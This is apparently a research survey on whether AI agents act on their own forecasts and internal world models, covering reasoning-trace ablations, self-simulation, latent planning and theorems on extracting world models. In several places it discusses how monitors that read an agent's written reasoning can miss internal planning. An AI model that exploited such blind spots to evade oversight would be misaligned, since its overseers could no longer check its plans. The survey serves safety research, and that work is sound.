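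The developers of proprietary models release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, with 9,696 reasoning traces from 1,092 games. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered, the second contains the opponent's replies it considered, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces. GPT-5's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the human ones, where 1 means identical, and three-quarters matched exactly.

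Models that searched more won more games. GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, the extra reasoning very likely caused the improvement. Across models, the benefit came from breadth, the number of candidate moves considered. Depth, the number of moves a model looked ahead, didn't help predict its win rate once the analysis accounted for breadth. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and 14 models are too few to separate their effects well.

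#### Fitting rules to the moves

To test whether the deeper levels of the trees influenced the moves, Chen and colleagues compared several choice models. All of them score a board position $s$ with a formula $h(s)$, which gives credit for central pieces and for unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts credit for the opponent's. The myopic model values each candidate move by the position right after it, so $V(s) = h(s)$, and ignores the rest of the tree. The full-tree model applies the formula only at the ends of the tree and works backwards:

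$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{at the end of a branch} \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if it is the model's turn} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if it is the opponent's turn,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the next positions in the tree. Under either rule, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to $e^{V}$. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Candidate move | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
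|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

The myopic model favours A, and the full-tree model favours B, because the opponent has a strong answer to A.

The myopic model predicted the real moves better than the full-tree model for every language model with enough data. When their predictions differed, the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512. A third model combined the two by giving the deeper levels a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the example, A's value becomes $3 - 5\gamma$ and B's becomes $2 - \gamma$, so B has the higher value once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every language model.

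The word "myopic" overstates how short-sighted the models are, because the scoring formula counts the opponent's existing threats. A player using this formula can block a line of three without imagining the opponent's next move. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

The full-tree model may also be at a disadvantage because the written trees are incomplete. Suppose a language model works out the opponent's best reply to its preferred move but not to the alternatives. The full-tree model then evaluates the preferred move after a damaging reply and the alternatives before any reply, so it undervalues the preferred move. It could therefore predict the language model's moves badly even if the language model had used its lookahead sensibly.

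#### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A second experiment avoids both problems. Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose a move again from what remained. Deleting only the final paragraphs, which announce the decision, changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted paragraphs about a particular candidate move.

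| Further deletion | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Only the deeper lookahead about the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Nothing about the chosen move, after restoring all depths | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the longest analysis | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

So the written reasoning affects the move, but the deeper lookahead has almost no effect when the paragraphs about the move itself are present. This is good evidence that the models don't use their deeper lookahead when they choose a move.

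It is weaker evidence that the lookahead never mattered, because a paragraph about the move itself may contain a verdict, such as "this square is safe", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the lookahead leaves that verdict in place. A stronger test would insert a deeper line in which the model's preferred move loses, then have the model rewrite everything after that line.

Human players seem to differ. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that a tree-search model predicted people's moves in this game better than a myopic one did. They estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and that experts look further than beginners. The language models' average depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting the moves of both players. But these figures come from different methods, because the researchers inferred people's search trees from their moves, whereas the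 language models' trees come from their own text. A tree inferred from moves will tend to fit those moves better than one read from a transcript.

Even if a monitor reads an agent's reasoning and finds that the agent has correctly predicted a disaster several steps ahead, the agent may not avoid it.

### Simulations that repeat what the agent knows

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studies agents that do read their predictions. The agents play ALFWorld, the household game from the previous section. For each candidate action, a language model writes a note predicting what the game will show next. The same model then reads the note and rates the action from 1 to 9, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating.

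They kept this procedure fixed and changed only the notes. Each of the test's 1,590 decisions offered four candidate actions, one of them impossible in the current situation. A planning program with full knowledge of the game identified the best action. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
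| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its simulation of a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True observations raised performance by 8 to 11 points, and simulations of the wrong action lowered it by 5 to 8, so the models were clearly affected by the notes. Yet their own simulations helped no more than neutral text did.

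The most useful thing a simulation could reveal was whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes, it correctly rated taking the CD highest. But when it simulated going to the garbage can, where it already was, it predicted arriving and finding the CD. This raised the rating of the useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the top choice. With the true observation, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

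The two larger models predicted that only about a quarter of impossible actions would succeed. However, they recognized these actions most reliably in the decisions where they would have rated them lowest anyway. Simulations from the better-informed Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not help Gemma, which recognized impossible actions about as well as Qwen did. A prediction therefore improved the choice only when it gave the choosing model information it lacked.

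#### Why simulation still helped over whole episodes

The results were different when the agents played 134 complete games:

| Note beside each action | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| The purpose of the action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| The model's own simulation | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| True next observation | 88.8% | 77.6% |

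Qwen's simulations raised its success rate by 9 points, about as much as true observations did. Chen and Chen attribute this to the difference between making one decision and making a long series of them. Half of the single decisions came within the first three steps of a game, when the agent had little to remember. Over a whole game, the agent has to keep track of which shelves it has already searched. The command "go to shelf 3" doesn't show that the shelf was empty, but a simulation of going there usually repeats what the agent saw last time.

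The agent's behaviour fits this explanation. With simulations, 32% of Qwen's moves returned to a place it had already visited, down from 39%, and the average game shortened from 17.3 to 13.7 steps. A note that only repeated the agent's last observation, without predicting anything, produced 6 of the 9 points. The remaining 3 points amount to four games, so they could be due to chance.

The simulations also included guesses about places the agent hadn't seen. When Qwen followed a simulation that placed the missing object somewhere new, the object was there 32% of the time. Without simulations, a first visit to a place revealed the object only 16% of the time, so the guesses had some predictive value even though most were wrong. Success also depended on matching the simulations to their actions, and it dropped to 76.1% when Qwen read simulations of different actions.

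Gemma's improvement with simulation mostly reversed a loss that the rating procedure had caused. Gemma won 77.6% of games when it took its most likely action without rating alternatives. Rating the alternatives without notes lowered this to 70.9%, and simulation raised it to 76.9%.

A reminder can stop an agent from searching the same shelf twice, but it is much less useful for safety than a forecast because it can't warn the agent about a command whose effects the agent has never seen. The test with true observations shows that agents would often choose differently if they had an accurate warning.

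### Robots that imagine video before they move

World-action models are robot policies that learn to generate both a short prediction of future video and the actions to take. As Yu showed, systems of this kind can forecast accurately and still only copy their demonstrators. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the predicted video affects the actions.

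The first experiment compared policies that could read the generated video while choosing actions with similar policies that could not. On familiar tasks, access to the video lowered success by 2 to 4 points. On tasks with changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or a rearranged scene, it raised success by 15 to 16 points. But the policies were trained separately, so the comparison can't show that a policy uses the video at the moment it acts.

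To test this directly, they altered the imagined future inside two trained policies. This future had two successive parts, stored in the network's compressed format. One intervention mixed random noise into both parts, and the other swapped their order.

| Change to the imagined future | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at the highest level, familiar and altered tasks | under 1% | no substantial loss |
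| Reversed order, familiar tasks | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11 points |
| Reversed order, altered tasks | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32 points |

The imagined future therefore influences the robot, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on the order of events and tolerate errors in the exact content.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because even the strongest noise was mixed with the original content at a strength of 0.5, so a network could still have recovered the broad outlines of the scene. A policy also can't be affected by the order unless it reads enough content to tell the earlier part from the later one. And the reversed sequences may have been so unlike the training data that they disrupted the network in ways that have little to do with planning. A more informative test would replace the imagined future with a plausible one in which the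 robot's hand goes to a different object, then check whether the real hand follows.

#### What the extra prediction objectives added

The same study compared ways of adding prediction to imitation learning. On familiar tasks, every auxiliary objective lowered success. On the altered tasks, adding video prediction raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. Predicting the next state from the current one and the robot's actions raised it only marginally, although a planner needs this form of prediction to compare actions. Inferring the actions from the video slightly lowered success.

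Training on all the objectives from the start did about 4 points worse than imitation with video prediction. Introducing the other objectives only in the last fifth of training gave the best result, 83.2%. The video objective helped most with new camera angles, where it added 13 points, and didn't help when the robot's starting position or the layout changed. This suggests that it made the network's vision more robust rather than improving its predictions of what its actions would do. The comparison also lacked a control trained on mismatched videos, so the gain may not depend on predicting the right future.

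On recordings of real robots, policies with video prediction matched the human operators' actions more closely. No robot carried out the predicted actions, and the noise and reversal tests took place only in simulation.

### Agents that follow edited reasoning

In some settings, an agent's written reasoning strongly affects what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small language models on a file-management task. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a message indicated that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The agent could always work this out from the history, but only by combining several messages.

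They took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text right before the command. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. Each share is based on 43 to 128 attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock | 32% | 16% |
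| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots serve as a placebo, and their failure to help shows that the benefit of reasoning depends on its content. The accurate table gave the models the correct state of every file, but they still often moved files that it listed as locked. They did much better when they also worked out in words what to do given that state.

The researchers then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Neither model ever moved the locked file when given its own reasoning. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, even though the history showed it was locked. When the file's lock had changed during the history, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

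Robots can respond in the same way. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose policy writes a short description of the scene and its next movement before acting. When they changed the object in the instruction, for example from a stove to a box of cream cheese, success at the original task fell by about 86 points. Giving the policy the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 of those points, although the instruction was still wrong. When they instead kept the correct instruction and changed the objects in the reasoning, success fell by 20.8 points.

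These results are consistent with the four-in-a-row study, where deleting everything about the chosen move also often changed the decision, but the detail further down the tree had little effect. Similarly, when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about a file's lock and left the rest of the reasoning intact, the move changed in just one pair. Plausibly, agents act on the conclusion of their reasoning, and a forecast matters only if it changes that conclusion. The edited texts in both studies dealt mainly with the present state and the next action, so they don't show that agents act on long-range predictions.

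Training can also improve actions without improving the reasoning that accompanies them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The trained model often predicted a better path even where a human annotator found its explanation unchanged or worse. The researchers then rewarded a model for explanations that matched the scene, followed logically and agreed with the chosen path. In artificially altered scenes with rare events, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading driving model. But, as the researchers note, an explanation can pass all these checks and still be a rationalization of a decision the network made in some other way.

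### Planning that stays inside the network

An agent may also look ahead without writing anything down. The strongest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network with the search switched off. On its own, the network chooses a move after processing the board once.

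They used chess puzzles with a known best line of play. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, recorded the network's activations on the changed board, and copied some of them into its processing of the original. The network keeps separate activations for each square, so they could copy activations one square at a time.

The network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player would move a piece on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting that square's activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Overwriting the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth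 of the puzzles, deleting a single number in this component reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

A probe could also identify the player's later move with 92% accuracy. The interventions show that the network used this information, whereas the probe's accuracy alone would show only that the information was present.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so their result shows that such lookahead can happen but does not measure how often. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of lookahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance and varied greatly between types of position. The network also seems to evaluate more than one line of play. When there were two good lines and Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered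 for one, the network often switched to the other.

#### Planned words in language models

Language models show more limited signs of the same ability. Hanna and Ameisen call something latent planning when a model's internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare the text leading up to it. In their simplest example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate the noun.

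Among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Some internal features represented the upcoming noun. Switching these off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely. So the features affected the choice, and the medium-sized models had a weak version of the same mechanism.

Planning over a whole line of verse was much rarer. When the researchers altered the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models often ended the second line with the new rhyme. But the words before it didn't set up the new rhyme any better than the original words had. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had reported stronger planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it.

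*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows clearly that a probe can read information the network doesn't use. In large models from three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the word at the end of the first line. Since Llama is the largest of the three, size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans at the line break.

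These findings may not apply fully to the strongest current systems. The four-in-a-row traces came from models released in 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was the most capable model that Qian and colleagues gave access to a simulator. Chen and Chen used more recent open models, which also gained nothing from their own simulations when making single decisions, but the largest had only 31 billion parameters. More capable models may make better use of written lookahead. They may also do more of their planning internally, where a monitor that reads only their text would miss it.

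## What robust behaviour implies about an agent's internal model

An agent's behaviour is also evidence about what it has learned. An agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes may have to know how the environment works, whether or not anyone trained it to predict next states. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make this idea precise, one for agents that cope with many changes to their environment and the other for agents that can reach many goals.

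### Agents that cope with every change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a decision with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects. The graph contains a decision, a utility (a number for how well things turn out) and chance variables for everything else. In the first hospital from earlier, the decision is whether to prescribe the drug, and the utility is the patient's chance of survival. Resistance and blood pressure are chance variables, and an arrow from blood pressure to the decision shows that the physician can observe blood pressure.

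The environment can change through local interventions, each of which applies a fixed rule to one variable regardless of the values of the others. An intervention might give everyone high blood pressure, move an object two metres to the left, or swap the values of a yes-or-no variable. A mixture applies several such interventions, each with some probability. Some changes also hide part of what the agent normally sees. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the changed environment.

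Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret, measured in expected utility, is at most $\delta$ after every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may be missing. At zero regret, the model is exact. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

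The theorem requires that the observer know the utility function and that the best decision depend on the state of the environment. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, such as those in which a variable changes only the spread of the utility, not its average. The most restrictive condition is that the decision can't influence any chance variable that affects the utility. This fits diagnosis or image classification, but not a robot whose actions change the scene. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof. Kori and Russo cite a later paper, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation", which appears from its title to make that extension.

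### How a switch of action reveals a probability

The hospital example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent must choose one treatment for all patients without seeing their blood pressure. An observer knows how each kind of patient responds to the drug, but doesn't know that a quarter of patients are resistant. If a share $x$ of patients is resistant, the survival rate is $x$ with the drug and $0.3 + 0.4x$ without it, so the drug is better when $x$ is above one half.

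The observer now tells the agent about a mixed intervention that leaves a patient unchanged with probability $q$ and makes them resistant with probability $1-q$. If the natural rate of resistance is $p$, the new rate is $x = 1 - q(1-p)$. The table shows the results for the true value, $p = 0.25$.

| $q$ | Share resistant | Survival with drug | Survival without drug | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
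| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.55 | drug |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | no drug |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | no drug |

The observer sees only the agent's choices. An agent with no regret switches actions at $q = 2/3$, where $x$ must equal one half. Solving $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $p = 0.25$. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switch by drawing $q$ at random many times and counting how often the agent picks each action. Here the agent would choose the drug in about two-thirds of the draws.

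Regret makes the estimate less precise. An agent with a regret of up to 0.03 could switch anywhere between $q = 0.60$ and $q = 0.73$, so the observer could only conclude that between 17% and 32% of patients are resistant.

The same method reveals the direction of causation. Suppose the observer also gives everyone high blood pressure. This doesn't make anyone resistant, so an agent with no regret still switches at $q = 2/3$. An agent that had learned only that patients with high blood pressure are resistant would prescribe the drug at every $q$. At $q = 1$, 25% of its patients would survive instead of 40%. To recover the whole graph, the algorithm starts with the direct causes of the utility, then finds the causes of those causes, and so on.

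Richens and Everitt tested the method in 1,000 random environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered the causal model from policies alone and measured how its accuracy varied with regret. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after such changes, even for a different utility. Adapting to all these changes therefore requires the same information as knowing the causal model.

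### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees the full state. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage, such as losing the only copy of a database.

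A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, as in "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", or as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The agent also follows a deterministic policy, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

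Suppose an observer wants to know the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The extraction algorithm has four steps:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can start with action $a$, then try $a$ in state $s$ a total of $m$ times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times. Or it can start with a different action $b$, make the same $m$ attempts and reach $s'$ more than $k$ times.
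2. Look at the agent's first action, which commits it to one of the alternatives.
3. Raise $k$ until the agent first starts with $a$, and call this value $k^*$.
4. Estimate $P$ as $(k^* - \tfrac{1}{2})/m$.

The agent can't control how often it reaches $s'$, so it does best by betting on the more likely alternative. If $P = 0.3$ and $m = 100$, there is a 46% chance of reaching $s'$ at most 29 times and a 55% chance of reaching it at most 30 times. A perfect agent therefore switches at $k = 30$, which gives an estimate of 0.295.

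Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so $m$ attempts require a depth of $n = 2m+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the paper gives the error's scaling as $O(\delta/\sqrt n) + O(1/n)$. With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 201, the bound is about 0.05. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ would need nine times the depth for the same accuracy. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about the environment, provided its guarantee covers long enough goals.

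The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which may matter most for safe planning. Suppose a command corrupts a file once in a thousand uses, and the agent can restore the file from a backup. In fewer than 693 uses, the command is more likely to corrupt no files than to corrupt at least one. A perfect agent will therefore respond to goals that involve so few uses exactly as if corruption were impossible.

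#### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

A second theorem covers agents that only have to bring about something at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, we can't use its policy to bound any individual transition probability. Its choices reveal at most which action is more likely to produce a result. For example, an agent that picks the command less likely to delete a file would make the same choice whether the two risks were 1% and 2% or 50% and 90%.

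This result is about what good performance requires, so short-sighted agents may still learn probabilities. A next-state predictor, for example, may learn them very well.

#### Testing the extraction algorithm

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error of the extracted probabilities.

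| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average regret was low. This is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to fail on some goals.

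However, each agent already had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can extract a model from such agents using their choices alone. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents without an explicit model must have learned one anyway. The errors also barely fell beyond depth 50, probably because the agents' own models were imperfect.

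### Chance and hidden states

Many agents choose actions partly at random, and few see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer can learn nothing about $P$ from its choices. If $\delta$ is below one half, the observer can look for the point where the agent begins to favour the other alternative. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, with the maximum error rising from about 0.05 to 0.07 in the example with $P = 0.3$, 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$.

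The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, because the goals have no deadline. Its only real decision is which alternative to bet on, and it needs to know $P$ to bet well. But the goals refer to true states that the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in this environment could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes points out that a time limit might also break the proof.

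Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can ask the agent to choose between reaching $s'$ several times in a row and missing it several times in a row. The theorem therefore requires less of the agent, which no longer has to handle goals with a huge number of alternatives.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case condition with a limit on average regret, which is closer to what a developer can measure. In fully observed environments, low average regret on these bets still implies that the observer can recover transition probabilities that are accurate on average. When the state is partly hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions about the tested outcomes.

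A bound on average error can still allow a dangerous mistake. Nayebi's bound allows an average error about as large as the average regret, however deep the goals are. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, being completely wrong about one action in one state adds only 0.001 to the average error, yet that action could be the one that matters most for safety.

### How much competence the theorems assume

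The goals in these proofs in effect test what an agent knows about transition probabilities, so an agent that does well on them for every transition has information about those probabilities. The theorems are valuable because they make this connection exact, but they don't show that success at ordinary tasks requires an accurate model of everything. A web agent could be excellent at booking flights without knowing what most buttons on the airline's website do.

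Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent could meet the 2025 theorem's condition at every depth. They prove that for any fixed limit on the failure rate, a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses multiply over long tasks, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete a step is only 37% as likely to complete it 100 times in a row.

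This objection undermines the claim that deeper goals let an observer get any desired accuracy from an imperfect agent. It matters less at a fixed depth, where an imperfect agent can still meet the condition. The 2025 paper already addresses part of the objection, because its proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition and its experiment used agents that failed on some goals.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. For a transition on which the agent passes the relevant tests, they prove that the error is at most

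$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

This lets a developer focus on the few transitions that a plan depends on, such as submitting a payment. But the certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore audit an agent's knowledge of an environment only if the agent's developers already understand that environment.

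Ordinary training doesn't show that an agent has the competence that any of these theorems requires. A low training loss or a high benchmark score measures performance only in the situations tested, while Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret after every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. Good behaviour in a single environment supports much weaker conclusions.

The theorems may be more useful for showing when robustness can't be guaranteed. If the training data can't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret after all these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that has to cope with changes to both its inputs and the labels it predicts. Joint data on inputs and labels generally isn't enough to determine which causes which, so the classifier can't be guaranteed to adapt without further data or assumptions.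 Confounding and poor action coverage limit next-state prediction in the same way.

Even a perfectly robust agent may know nothing about harms outside its task. The 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence the utility. The delivery robot from earlier, whose reward ignored the vase, could have zero regret after every change and still not know that its route endangers the vase. The 2025 theorem would cover the vase only if the agent could also pursue goals that involve it. Nayebi makes the general point that no such theorem can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals don't require.

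### Extracting a model and consulting one

Richens and colleagues note that they prove a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose a developer calculates the best action for every goal and history in a small environment and stores the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table would meet the theorem's condition, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from its choices, even though the agent never predicts what an action will do.

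Extraction needs only the agent's choices, so it can work when the network's weights are private. But choices alone can't distinguish the table from an agent that simulates the future. Telling them apart requires intervening on the agent's predictions or activations, as in the previous section.

The extracted model may also differ from what the agent believes. The main theorem assumes that the agent performs well in the real environment, so the algorithm recovers the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if that model is wrong. An agent that knows a lot but plans badly may satisfy neither assumption, and the extracted model could then be a poor guide to both the environment and the agent's knowledge.

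Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models will help people check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than their overseers do. This would be very useful, but the current algorithm is far from practical for such agents. The small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An efficient search finds a switching point among 100 values in about seven questions, so a full extraction needs about 14,000. A computer with thousands of files has far too many states for this approach. The agent would also have to pursue the test goals as seriously as its real ones.

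### Changes that no action of the agent makes

A model extracted from a goal-directed agent in a fully observed environment describes the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not describe what happens when someone else changes part of the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities usually don't reveal how variables influence each other within the same time step.

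Suppose an agent runs a pump in a factory. Sometimes, after the agent increases the pump's speed, the pump stops and an alarm sounds in the same time step. The stopped pump may have set off the alarm, or the alarm may have triggered an automatic shutdown. Both explanations can give the same outcome probabilities for every action the agent can take, so it can plan perfectly without knowing which is right.

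If a technician disconnects the alarm, the first explanation predicts that the pump will still stop but nobody will hear a warning, while the second predicts that the pump will keep running. An agent needs to know which explanation is true to respond well to this change, and so does a planner deciding whether to recommend disconnecting the alarm. Coping with changes to the environment can therefore require more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

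## How far an agent's behaviour can be predicted after a distribution shift

Suppose an evaluator has watched the factory agent run its pump for a year and must predict what the agent will do once a technician disconnects the alarm. The agent's record fits both explanations of the shutdowns, so the evaluator can't tell which one the agent has learned. A correct prediction would give people time to step in. Chung, Niekum and Krueger, in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle about to run a red light.

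In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well an agent's choices in one environment can be predicted from its behaviour in another.

### What the evaluator assumes

The evaluator assumes that the agent has an internal model of its environment and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The internal model is a structural causal model that describes the agent's choices, and the agent's network doesn't have to contain anything like it.

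The evaluator also assumes that the agent is grounded. For every decision $d$, its beliefs about what will follow match what does follow in the training environment:

$$\widehat P_d(V) = P_d(V).$$

Here $V$ is the set of all observed variables, including the utility, and the hat marks the agent's beliefs. A perfect next-state predictor would be grounded if its training data met the two conditions in Yu's proof, no hidden common cause and full coverage. The results therefore apply even to an agent that learned to predict next states perfectly in training.

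Grounding covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions, not what the agent expects when something else changes. Richens and Everitt's theorem would help with those other changes, but it requires the agent to have low regret after every one of them, and this evaluator has seen the agent in only one environment.

Finally, the evaluator knows the agent's utility and the effects of every decision in training. The agent must therefore have tried each decision at least occasionally, which is another form of action coverage.

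### Two models that disagree only after the change

In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but the evaluator sees only each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome. The agent will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives them all high blood pressure. The table shows two internal models the agent might have.

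| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers in training (both models) | Recovers after the change, first model | Recovers after the change, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | on 1 | on 1 | on 1 |
| 2 | low | on 1 | on neither | on 0 |
| 3 | low | on 0 | on 1 | on 0 |
| 4 | high | on either | on either | on either |
| 5 | low | on neither | on 1 | on 0 |
| Recovery rate on treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
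| Recovery rate on treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models agree on everything that the agent or the evaluator could observe in training. After the change, an agent with the first model chooses treatment 1, and an agent with the second chooses treatment 0. More records from the training environment wouldn't help the evaluator predict which treatment the agent will choose. Knowing how real patients respond to the second drug wouldn't be enough either, because the agent might have learned the wrong model.

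### How wide the range is

Bellot and colleagues measure the agent's preference between two decisions by the difference in their expected utility under the agent's model of the new environment. For two treatments, this difference is $\Delta$, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0. The evaluator can't determine $\Delta$ exactly but can calculate bounds on it.

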